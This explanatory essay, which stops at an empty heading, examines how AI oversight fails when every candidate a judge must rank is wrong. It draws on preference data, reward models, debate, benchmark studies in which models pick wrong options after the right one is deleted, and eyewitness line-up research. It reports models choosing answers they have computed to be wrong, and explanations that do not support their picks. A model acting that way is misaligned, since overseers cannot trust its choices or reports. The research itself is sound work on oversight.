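# Oversight when the correct answer is absent from the options a judge is given

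## What goes wrong when a judge must choose and no option is right?

People who build and supervise language models, the programs behind chatbots, often have no answer key to check the output against, so they have a person or another model compare several answers and pick the best. Much of AI oversight, which means checking AI systems' output so that somebody can correct it, train on it or stop it, relies on this method. The method works when at least one of the answers is good, but when all of them are wrong, the judge still picks one of them as the best.

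A judge is told to name the best answer to "What is 17 × 24?" from 398, 418 and 428. The correct answer, 408, is not among them. A judge who can multiply will see that all three are wrong but must still name one. The closest are 398 and 418, each off by ten, so the judge might pick between them at random and name 418. A judge who only estimates the product as 20 × 20 would probably name 398. Both choices are reasonable given the instructions.

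Data of this sort usually consist of the question, the answer the judge chose and the answers the judge rejected. The entry here is "17 × 24, chosen 418, rejected 398 and 428". If the list had contained the correct answer, 408, instead of 418, the entry would be "17 × 24, chosen 408, rejected 398 and 428". The two entries have the same fields, and neither shows whether the chosen answer is correct. Someone who already knows the product can tell them apart, but wouldn't need the judge to answer the question.

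A quick test would have ruled out all three answers. Since 24 is divisible by 3, the product must be too, and none of 398, 418 and 428 is. But this test does not show which answer is closest. Rounding favours 398 but cannot rule it out. A judge can therefore be able to pick the best answer without being able to tell whether any answer is good enough, or the reverse.

### Ranking and accepting

A judge is any person or model that evaluates answers, and a candidate is one of the answers it evaluates. In a forced choice, the judge must pick one candidate and cannot reject them all. A relative judgement compares candidates with each other ("418 is better than 428"), while an absolute judgement holds a candidate to a standard regardless of the others ("418 is wrong").

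Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, put the two kinds of judgement into one small model. They studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote for either one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Suppose the voter perceives the answers as having quality *q*₁ and *q*₂, and has an acceptance threshold *r*, the lowest quality that this voter will let pass. The voter turns both answers down when

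max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*

and otherwise prefers whichever is better. To apply this to the multiplication, let quality be minus the distance from 408, and let the threshold be zero, since only the exact product will do. The candidates score −10, −10 and −20. The largest of these is below zero, so all three fail. A forced choice removes *r* from the procedure. The output then depends only on which *q* is largest, and if every candidate got worse by the same amount the winner would not change.

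Visitors to the Arena rejected both answers in 17% of some 1.8 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024. Many protocols don't allow this. One judge prompt in *Judging the Judges* (2026) reads "You MUST pick exactly one, even if both are similar." Another, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), presents four answers and ends with "You must make one choice." Human annotators get similar rules. Those who compared research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had to pick the better report and could not declare a tie or give absolute scores.

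Allowing a tie does not repair this. A judge who declares a tie between 398 and 418 has ranked them equal, which is true, and has conveyed nothing about 408. As Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, the usual rating systems for arena votes take a draw as a sign of equal ability and pull the two models' ratings together. They do so whether both answers were excellent or both were useless. (Tang and colleagues doubt that draws show equal ability at all, and think they mostly reflect the question.)

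Designers still have reasons to force a choice. Standard training on comparisons needs a winner and a loser, and absolute scores have problems too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

### Where the judges sit

Zheng and colleagues also named the common formats. In pairwise comparison, a model judge receives a question and two answers and outputs which is better, or a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer alone. In reference-guided grading, it is also given a reference solution for comparison. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise for judging one, two or many answers at a time.

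In single-answer grading, a judge can give 418 a low mark without comparing it to anything. Whether the low mark has any effect depends on the next step. If a program collects three marks and keeps the answer with the highest, the selection is still relative, even though each mark was absolute. The mark can also be vague. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for one number from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together, and a tidy, well-explained 418 might do well on helpfulness and clarity. A reference solution, if one is available, would show the judge that 418 is wrong.

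Because human comparisons are slow and expensive, developers use them to train a reward model, which replaces the human judge by giving each answer a numerical score. In best-of-*N* sampling, they generate *N* answers and return the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, they also train the language model on high-scoring answers, and the results depend on how they select those answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with five questions and four answers to each, where the top scores for the five questions are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the best answer to each question includes the 0.6. Keeping the five best answers overall includes two for the third question and none for the fifth. Only the second rule can leave a question with no selected answer, and it does so because answers to other questions scored higher, whether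 or not the 0.6 answer was right.

Debate is a proposed way to help a person judge questions that are too complicated to judge unaided. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents play a zero-sum game in which each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which agent wins. The agents can give any answer and aren't limited to a fixed list. But if one opens with 398, the other opens with 418, and neither mentions the correct answer, 408, the judge still has to declare a winner.

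### Three ways for the right answer to be missing

The correct answer may be missing simply because nobody produced it. This is the usual reason when the candidates are a model's own attempts, as in best-of-*N*, the collection of human comparisons and most reinforcement learning on language models. The training set in *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) consists of 595 mathematics problems that a model had failed on all 64 attempts at each. Even a highly skilled judge choosing among those attempts would pick a wrong answer every time.

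In other cases the right answer exists but is missing from the list. This happens in multiple-choice tests, and it could happen whenever an assistant offers its user a short list of plans. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should apply what it remembers of a user's preferences, two annotators checked about 400 situations with four candidate replies each. Both found no acceptable reply in 20 situations, and at least one found none in 46, so people do not always agree that an answer is missing. A faulty answer key has much the same effect, even when the right answer is on the list. If the key gives 418 for 17 × 24, a judge who grades by it will mark 408 wrong. Automatic graders used in training can have the same fault.

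Finally, the question may have no right answer. "What is the largest prime number?" has none because there are infinitely many primes, so the only good reply is one that rejects the question. If every candidate names a number, the judge must again choose among wrong answers, as with 398, 418 and 428. Matters of taste are a milder case. The textbook on human feedback gives the example of choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. No fact settles which is better, but a reader could find both poor, so an acceptance threshold still makes sense as a standard of quality rather than of truth. Sometimes the judge has no real preference and answers to satisfy the task. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls such a response a "non-attitude", and it looks like any other vote in the data.

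The remedy depends on why no option is right. More attempts may produce an answer that nobody has found yet, but they can't help when the question has no answer, such as what the largest prime is. A better list of options can improve a multiple-choice test, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer key.

### Being unsure which, and knowing that it is none

Having no right option is a different problem from being unsure which option is right. Suppose a judge who cannot multiply is given 398, 408 and 418, and the correct product is 408. A calculator or a second judge would fix the uncertainty. If the options are instead 398, 418 and 428, the judge would only learn from a calculator that all three are wrong, and would still need another candidate.

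The two situations can look alike from outside, and a simple confidence score can even get them backwards. Suppose the judge who cannot multiply gives 398, 408 and 418 a one-third chance each. Another judge, shown 398, 418 and 428, puts 99% on the answer not being listed, 0.9% on 398 and 0.05% on each of the others. A protocol that records probabilities only for the listed answers rescales the last three figures to 90%, 5% and 5%. A rule that sends a question to an expert whenever the top figure is below one half would then refer the first judge's question, even though the right answer is listed, and accept the second judge's answer of 398 with 90% confidence.

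The nearest established distinction comes from research on classifiers with a reject option, which lets them decline to decide. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. A model rejects for ambiguity when it cannot recover the right label in some region of the data, for instance because two classes overlap there. It rejects for novelty when an example is too unlike its training data. A common rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) also uses, is to reject when the highest class probability falls below a threshold that depends on the penalty for rejecting. The parallel with judging is useful but loose, because the right answer can be missing from the options even when the question is ordinary, as when a judge is asked for 17 × 24 and the list lacks 408.

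Adding judges helps when they are uncertain which option is better, but it helps little when the correct answer is missing. The guidelines for comparing research reports require at least three annotators per pair and a majority vote. This is supposed to absorb the remaining ambiguity, which seems right for close calls. But if three careful people must choose between 398 and 428 when both are wrong, they will all choose 398, and their unanimous vote will look like the strongest evidence in the file.

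### Why hard questions are the likeliest to have only wrong candidates

If a model gets a question right with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that all *N* attempts are wrong is (1 − *p*)^*N*. *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses the same term in a formula for the chance that a group of attempts is all right or all wrong. With eight attempts, all the candidates are wrong about 0.4% of the time if the model's success rate is 50%, 66% if it is 5%, and 92% if it is 1%. With 64 attempts, the last two figures fall to about 4% and 53%. If the model cannot solve the question at all, every candidate will be wrong regardless of the number of attempts.

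Researchers run into this problem in group-relative training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each answer by how it compares with others sampled for the same question. If an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a group of wrong answers all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of such problems the "dead zone", and *VeriGate* (2026) points out that learning stalls on these problems, where the model most needs a signal. With a checker, developers can at least see that learning has stalled. If a judge ranks the answers instead, developers can no longer see the dead zone, because the judge still ranks one answer best when all eight in a group are wrong.

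A question that is hard to answer can also be hard to judge. Irving and colleagues proposed debate because a flaw in an answer may be too subtle for a human to detect, and people want oversight most on questions they cannot settle themselves. But some hard questions have answers that are easy to check. A finished sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, and according to the textbook on human feedback, telling a good answer from a bad one is generally far easier than writing a good one. Where that is true, a judge could notice that every candidate fails, and only the protocol prevents the judge from rejecting them all. The worst case is a question that is hard both to answer and to check, because even a judge allowed to reject every option may not know to do so.

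### Two harms

One harm is false acceptance, which means choosing, approving or rewarding a candidate that is wrong or unacceptable. Somebody may then put the wrong answer, 418, into an invoice, or an agent may carry out the least bad of four bad plans. A later check can still prevent the damage if whoever receives the winner treats it as the best of a list and doesn't assume it passed a test.

The other harm is that training rewards the wrong answer. This happens even if nobody acts on 418, as long as it is recorded as the "chosen" answer. The damage may also spread further, since a wrong invoice is a single error, while training changes how the model answers other questions. The textbook on human feedback says that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that models can still learn when every answer in a comparison is wrong. How much harm this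 does depends on which answers are compared. Preferring 398 to 428 at least rewards the answer closer to 408, but 418 and 398 are equally far from 408, so preferring 418 rewards an arbitrary choice.

Developers can try to keep such cases out of training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset whose annotators, working for the chip company NVIDIA, could mark a pair "Neither response is valid". The team then removed every sample with even one such mark. This keeps the reward model from learning to treat the better of two invalid answers as a winner. But it also discards the annotators' explicit judgments that neither answer was valid, and comparisons alone are a poor substitute for such judgments. The remaining data contains thousands of pairs in which one answer beat another, but none that an annotator marked as having no valid answer.

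## Do language models notice that the right option is missing?

Multiple-choice tests make false acceptance easy to measure because they come with an answer key. To create a no-valid-option item, an experimenter takes a question such as 17 × 24, with the options 398, 408, 418 and 428, and deletes the correct answer, 408. The language model taking the test acts as the judge, and any remaining option it picks is wrong.

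The experimenter decides what the model may do instead of picking one of the listed answers. The experimenter can replace 408 with "None of the above", so that the model rejects the other answers by choosing a lettered option. The instructions can permit abstention, for example by allowing the word "none" as an answer. Or the experimenter can mention no alternative and see whether the model objects.

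A model's score depends heavily on whether and how the test lets it reject the options. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, tested the same questions about video clips in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rejected the listed answers 34% of the time when "none of the above" was an option, 44% when the instructions permitted rejection, and 2% when the instructions didn't mention rejection. None of the eleven models on that test objected unprompted more than 2.4% of the time.

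That near-zero rate is hard to interpret, though. InternVL3.5, one of the open models in the study, answered multiple-choice items with an average of 1.0 token, just the letter of an option. A model that answers this way cannot report that the right option is missing, even if it has detected this. Versions of the test that let the model reject all the options are more informative.

Even then, a wrong pick may not be a failure to notice. The model may have been unable to work out the answer, in which case it could have erred even with 408 on the list. A leftover option may also be right, for instance because the question writer listed the same value twice in different forms.

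### Early results

To control for missing knowledge, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. When they replaced the right option with "None of the above", GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, chose it on about 60% of the questions, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on about 20%.

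The researchers proposed that a model picks whichever option seems least wrong, without treating the rest as false. If so, it should also accept some wrong options when shown one option at a time. On general-knowledge questions presented this way, Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 95% and rejected 73%. The researchers also returned to questions the models had got wrong and asked them to select every option that might be correct. The new selections included the right option 79% to 94% of the time, and usually the earlier wrong pick as well. Both results fit a judge that can rank options but has a low threshold for accepting them.

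Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They compared how confidently models said yes to right and wrong options, and average confidence for wrong options was between 84% and 99% of that for right ones. But the average for wrong options includes only cases where the model mistakenly said yes, so it doesn't show how models rate wrong options in general.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 91% to 66% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90% to 60% when "None of the above" replaced the right option. Scores stayed close to the originals when it replaced a wrong option, so the phrase's presence alone does little to lower them.

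Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, replaced a randomly chosen option with "None of the above" in questions from six standard tests. The average score of 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. On a four-option question, the right answer is removed only a quarter of the time, so the loss on those questions alone was probably much larger than 12 points.

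*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 68 medical exam questions, before and after replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician had confirmed that the new option was right for each question. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 63 correct answers to 57 and from 65 to 54, respectively. The other four models each lost between 18 and 26 questions, with Llama 3.3 70B dropping from 55 to 29. The sample is small, and DeepSeek-R1's loss rests on six questions, but every model did worse.

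A model can reason correctly and still pick a wrong option, so such drops don't by themselves show that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning, as Bedi and colleagues took them to. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had people check the models' working on 300 school arithmetic problems where the right choice was always "Something else". GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of them but chose "Something else" on only 17%. For Llama 3 8B the figures were 77% and 19%. Some models kept recalculating until they could match a listed number, but GPT-4o chose "Something else" on 98% of the problems.

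A correct rejection can also be misleading, because the model may have reached it through faulty reasoning. On deductive puzzles, GPT-4o chose "Something else" 84% of the time but reasoned correctly on only 42% of the problems. Faulty reasoning often leads to an answer that isn't listed, which makes "Something else" the natural choice. *RealFin* (2026) reports a similar gap on finance questions, where several models correctly picked "none of the above" but gave explanations that did not support it.

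### Questions the models had already solved

The most careful test on recent models separates whether a model knows the answer from whether it rejects a list that lacks it. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, started with 1,237 ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They had ChatGPT and Gemini screen each question for problems, then reviewed the doubtful cases themselves. One question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The key gives "1:04", evidently meaning 1:4, but the options also include "15:60", so deleting the keyed answer would still leave a correct one. Kim and Jung dropped 72 questions because another option could be correct and 47 because the key looked wrong, which left 1,118.

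They asked each model the original questions three times and counted a question as solved only if the model got it right every time. They then deleted the right option and asked again. In the prompt, they told the model that it would score +4 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for the word ABSTAIN. They also told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct, and to write out its reasoning before answering. Every remaining option was wrong, so the best available score was 0, for abstaining.

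| Model | Correct with the full list (%) | Wrong picks after deletion, all questions (%) | Wrong picks after deletion, solved questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5 | 16.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1 | 18.9 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
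| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

GPT-5 had solved 1,080 questions with the full list of options. When the right option was removed, it picked a wrong one on 10.2% of them, or about 110. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19.4%, or roughly 200. With the full list, Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.0 Flash, but it made about twice as many wrong picks once the right option was removed, so the usual test score is a poor guide to this behaviour.

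The table doesn't cleanly rank the models, because each has its own set of solved questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looks best in the last column, but only 77% of its responses to the no-valid-option items were complete and readable, and the rates cover only such responses. Kim and Jung ran GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting and Claude Sonnet 5 at medium, and more reasoning might well reduce the errors.

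Changing the penalty made almost no difference. Kim and Jung halved it to 0.5 and doubled it to 2 for six of the models, and the rate of wrong picks on solved questions never changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. For GPT-5-mini, the rate was 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% as the penalty rose. Even the mildest penalty should have been enough to deter these picks. Under the standard scores, a guess is worth making only if its chance of being right is above one in five, and a model that has worked out an answer and can't find it on the list has hardly any chance of guessing right.

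The instruction mattered much more. Kim and Jung compared three versions. The first gave only the scores and asked the model to maximise its expected score, the second also told it to abstain if unsure, and the third, the standard one, told it to abstain if no choice was correct. Gemini 3.0 Flash made wrong picks on 31%, 33% and 9% of its solved questions under the three versions, and GPT-5-mini on 24%, 22% and 13%. For GPT-4.1-mini, telling it to abstain if unsure raised the rate from 41% with the scores alone to 48%.

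This looks like the difference between being unsure which option is right and knowing that none is. A model that has just computed the answer is not unsure of it, so an instruction about uncertainty doesn't obviously apply. The instruction that worked best referred directly to the case where no option is right. An overseer who only tells a judge to speak up when in doubt may therefore miss many cases where the judge is sure of the answer but it isn't among the options.

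In two transcripts, GPT-5-mini worked out the right answer but chose a wrong option after the correct one was deleted. One question asks for the sum of an infinite series. With the full list, the model calculated about 1.58198 and chose 1.581. After the deletion, it calculated the same value, called 1.618 the closest choice, and picked it. The other question asks how many vertices a graph needs before it must contain either three vertices that are all connected or two that are not. The model found the right answer, 3, and wrote that "3 is not among the choices". It then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that "the intended answer must be 6".

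In the graph example, the model noticed that the right option was missing and wrote this in its reasoning, but chose a wrong option anyway. A score based on final letters does not distinguish this from a failure to notice, whereas anyone reading the reasoning would have learned that the list was faulty.

Outside mathematics the results were much worse. Kim and Jung took 400 MMLU questions from many subjects and kept 340 after the same kind of filtering. GPT-5-mini answered 94% of these correctly with the full list of options. After the correct option was deleted, it picked a wrong one on 46.5% of the 340 questions, and on 42.2% of those it had answered correctly with the full list. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 40.3% and 32.7%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test covered only two models and differs from the mathematics set in more than subject.

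### How much missing knowledge explains

In mathematics, wrong picks do not become rare on solved questions, as they would if ignorance caused most of them. Restricting the count to solved questions lowers GPT-5's rate of wrong picks by only 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 1.3. GPT-4.1-nano knew far less, but its rate still falls only from 52% to 46%.

But picking the right option three times doesn't prove that a model knows the answer, since it could have eliminated the others. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much elimination helps. They pooled the options from several questions about the same text and asked the model to match each question to its answer. This shouldn't lower the score of a model that recognises the right answers, but a model that relied on discarding three poor options now also has to rule out plausible answers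 to the other questions. On QuALITY, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 points and the weakest models lost 24.

So for some "solved" questions, especially those solved by weaker models, the model may have chosen the right option only because it looked like the best of the four. When that option is deleted, the model makes the same comparison among the remaining three. This is the least-incorrect-option hypothesis again, and it may explain why models notice a missing answer more easily in mathematics. In a calculation, the model can work out the answer before looking at the options and then check each option against it, but in a question about business ethics it may only be able to compare the options with each other.

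Tam and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results. College mathematics scores fell by 18% when "None of the above" was right, while business ethics scores fell far more (the paper gives 48% in one place and 66% in another). GPT-5-mini's results on the two question sets also fit the explanation. No one seems to have tested it directly, for example by making a model commit to an answer before it sees the options.

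Comparing models' answers with and without prior reasoning gives indirect support. When Kim and Jung also told models to answer without explanation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made wrong picks on 70% of its solved questions instead of 14%, although its ordinary accuracy collapsed too. In the video tests, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL to check each option against the clip before answering. Its rate of choosing "none of the above" rose from 17% to 48%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by three points. The checking used about a thousand tokens per answer instead of eight.

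When Wang and colleagues showed models more frames of each video, ordinary accuracy rose, but the models rejected lists with no correct answer less often. To test whether the longer input was the cause, the team gave Gemma 3 12B the same eight frames with the last one repeated eight times, and its rejection rates hardly changed. Sixteen different frames lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.4% when the instructions permitted rejection, but only slightly when "none of the above" was a listed option. The extra frames improved the model's ranking of the options without improving its judgement of whether any was acceptable.

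### Obeying the instruction to choose

Many prompts forbid models from rejecting all the options. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models two wrong options and told them to respond only with A or B. In some trials they also warned that the right answer might be missing, in some they told the model to pick one regardless, and in others they added nothing. A model passed if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer itself.

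On simple addition, GPT-4o passed 0.9% of the time with the warning and never without it, although it always chose correctly when one of the two options was right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 99% of the time with the warning and almost never without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 97% of the time with the warning, 65% with nothing added and 57% when told to choose regardless. All of these models can almost certainly add, so many of the failures probably happened because the models followed the format.

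Training models to follow instructions seems to contribute to the problem. Before this training, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the time with nothing added, while the trained version passed 16% of the time. Some base models may pass only because they ignore the format and write out the sum. The damage isn't inevitable, though. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training, but the version trained further on feedback passed every time.

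In a more extreme test, Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one, while Llama 3.1 405B and the base Qwen model always refused. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), by contrast, two models that answer questions about images almost always chose "None of the above" when it was listed and the wrong options came from unrelated domains. The two tests used different models, but a model that picks "chair" as a sum may do so mainly because its prompt offers no better option.

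GPT-4o usually refused to choose when the options were unsafe or blatantly wrong. On 50 such questions in Góral and colleagues' format, with options such as mixing bleach with ammonia, it refused 88% of the time without a hint and 68% of the time when told to choose regardless. High stakes alone didn't have this effect, since models did as badly on medical exam questions as on arithmetic.

Kim and Jung's tests told models to abstain, so obedience can't explain the errors. The graph example suggests a related habit of assuming that the question's author meant one of the listed answers and looking for the most likely mistake. This is often sensible in an ordinary exam. Kim and Jung found 47 questions out of 1,237 where the answer key looked wrong, and a student who refused to answer every misprinted question would lose marks. But someone overseeing AI output needs to know when the computed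 answer doesn't match any on the list.

### The wording of the way out

Rewording "None of the above" changed models' scores, but no wording tested came close to fixing the problem. The phrase may be unfamiliar to models that could otherwise reject a list, since Tam and colleagues found it among the options in only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions. They tried other wordings on three models. GPT-4o mini scored 48% with "None of the above", 49% with a phrase saying that none of the options was correct, and 38% with "Answer not found". Llama 8B's scores ranged from 13% to 32%.

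Eltahir and colleagues made a more direct comparison on QuALITY, keeping the questions and the deleted answers the same. When "none of these" was one of the options, Gemma 3 12B gave a wrong answer to 56% of the unanswerable questions. This rose to 81% when only the instructions permitted "none", and to 97% when the model also had to choose from the long combined list. All eleven models did best when "none of these" was a lettered option, so the phrase itself can't be the main obstacle.

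Models also choose the printed option when the right answer is there. Ten of the eleven models made this error more often with the printed option than with the long list, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate rose from 14% to 27%. A single abstention rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the format used and the rate of needless abstention.

Training has a similar drawback. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions where "None of the above" was sometimes right. Its score rose from 29% to 58% on questions where that was the right answer, but fell from 64% to 55% on questions where it was a wrong option. The average still improved, so the model had probably learned something about when to reject the other options, but part of the gain came from choosing the phrase more readily. The improvement carried over to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the score on questions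 with no valid option rose from 18% to 39%.

### Leftover options that are nearly right

Some answers that these studies count as wrong may be reasonable. In one example from Tam and colleagues, the question asks about an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", but once that option is removed, "an embryo" is a reasonable choice. Elhady and colleagues call such questions "single best answer" questions, because removing the best option makes the next best one correct. They classified about 17% of a sample from MMLU this way by hand, and left such questions unchanged in their own test. Tam and colleagues also tried to exclude them with GPT-4o, but human checkers agreed with its decisions only 72% of the time.

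In the series question, 1.618 is wrong on any reading, but some other wrong picks come from arguable options or faulty keys. Kim and Jung's filter lowered GPT-5's rate of wrong picks on the mathematics questions it had solved from 13.5% to 10.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 23.0% to 19.4%. These flaws thus account for about three percentage points, and most of the errors remain.

The multi-domain result is less certain. Filtering lowered GPT-5-mini's rate of false acceptance by a similar amount, from 45.2% to 42.2%, but options written in words are harder to check than numbers, and Kim and Jung accept that some ambiguity may remain. The true rate could be noticeably below 42%, though only a great deal of hidden ambiguity would bring it down to the level in mathematics.

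Models can also be drawn to wrong options that resemble the right one. Wang and colleagues found that, after the correct answer was deleted, most open models chose "none of the above" less often on questions about the order or timing of events, where the wrong options resembled the deleted answer more closely. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this. Before the deletion, Qwen3-VL correctly answered 80% of the questions about perceiving events in time, compared with 67% of questions overall. After the deletion, it chose "none of the above" on only 9% of them, compared with 17% overall.

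Familiarity can also draw models to a wrong option, as can resemblance to the truth. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes small models that favored well-known names. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen2.5-7B chose a correct "None of the Above" 3.2% of the time and a popular name 67.5% of the time. If this is typical, some picks may be only the most familiar option rather than the least incorrect one, and a person who uses the chosen answer as a clue to the missing one could be misled.

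### Models released since mid-2026

Most of the models in these studies are old for late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 is the newest in Kim and Jung's table, and *Forty Questions* (2026) lists tests of it from 3 July. The only later model with results of this kind seems to be Gemini 3.8 Flash, which *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) dates to 2 September.

Eltahir and colleagues tested it without extended reasoning. On QuALITY, with the long combined list, it answered 17% of the questions whose correct answers had been deleted, the lowest rate of the eleven models. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 28%, and seven of the eight open-weight models answered between 87% and 100%. Part of the improvement over Gemini 3.6 Flash may come from greater caution, because the newer model also declined 20% of the questions whose answers were still on the list, compared with 14% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

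Its rate rose on more specialised material, to 31% on MMLU-Pro, 38% on GPQA and 54% on a medical exam with images. A human overseer would most need help with these kinds of questions.

There appear to be no results yet from tests that remove the right option for the stronger models of September 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. These models may do much better, especially with reasoning switched on, but their high scores on ordinary tests aren't enough to show this.

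## Do human judges notice that the right option is missing?

Psychologists have tested human judges on this problem for decades, using police line-ups. A witness looks at a suspect among several fillers, people the police know to be innocent, and says which of them, if any, committed the crime. When the suspect is innocent, no option is correct and the witness should pick nobody. Experimenters stage the crime, so they know whether the culprit is in the line-up.

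Witnesses make this mistake outside the laboratory too. Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, list 40 Americans whom DNA tests cleared after a conviction. In 36 of these cases at least one eyewitness had identified the wrong person.

### Taking the culprit out

In 1993 the psychologist Gary Wells published an experiment in which he removed the correct option from a line-up. Two hundred people witnessed a staged crime. Some then saw a line-up of the culprit and five fillers, while others saw only the same five fillers. Wells told all of them that the culprit might or might not be there.

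| Choice | Culprit present (%) | Culprit removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit | 54 | – |
| Most popular filler | 13 | 38 |
| The other four fillers | 12 | 30 |
| Nobody | 21 | 32 |

With the culprit in the line-up, 54% of people picked him and 21% picked nobody. If the 54% had recognised him and would have accepted no one else, removing him should have raised the share picking nobody to 75%. It rose to only 32%, so roughly four in five of those who picked the culprit would have picked an innocent person in his absence. This is an estimate, since different people saw the two line-ups. More than half of the displaced choices went to a single filler, presumably the one who looked most like the culprit.

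Wells (1984), in *Psychology of Lineup Identifications*, proposed that witnesses tend to choose whoever in the line-up looks most like the culprit. Someone always does, so a witness who decides this way cannot conclude that the culprit is absent. This relative-judgement theory closely resembles the later idea that language models pick the least incorrect option.

In a 1981 experiment, Malpass and Devine led some witnesses to believe that the culprit was in the line-up and gave them a form with no "none of these" option. When the culprit was absent, 78% of these witnesses picked somebody, compared with 33% of those who were warned that he might be absent and had a "none" option. Because the groups differed in both the warning and the form, the result doesn't show how much effect the warning had on its own. In another experiment, witnesses picked an innocent man far more often, and with more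 confidence, when he was the only one who fitted the culprit's description, but the overall share who picked somebody did not change.

Wells also looked for a way to identify unreliable witnesses. In his experiment, 192 students came in for what they thought was a study of video games and saw someone steal a video game. Half of them first saw a "blank" line-up with no suspect in it, after a warning that the culprit might not be present. Those who picked nobody from it were less likely than the other witnesses to make a false identification in the real line-up that followed. An overseer could test a judge of AI answers similarly, by occasionally including a list of answers all known to be wrong.

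### The case for showing one face at a time

If comparing faces misleads witnesses, the police can make comparison harder by using a sequential line-up, in which they show one face at a time and ask for a yes or no before showing the next. Witnesses can still compare each face with earlier ones, but they don't know whether a better match is coming, so they must rely more on their memory of the culprit.

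In 1985, Lindsay and Wells ran the first trial of lineups that show witnesses one face at a time, as McAdoo and Gronlund (2016) report in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*. When witnesses saw all the faces together, 58% identified the culprit if he was present, and 43% identified the innocent suspect if he was not. When they saw the faces one at a time, 50% identified the culprit and 17% identified the innocent suspect. Because the new method cut false identifications by more than half and correct ones only slightly, many policymakers adopted it.

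### A low threshold gives the same result

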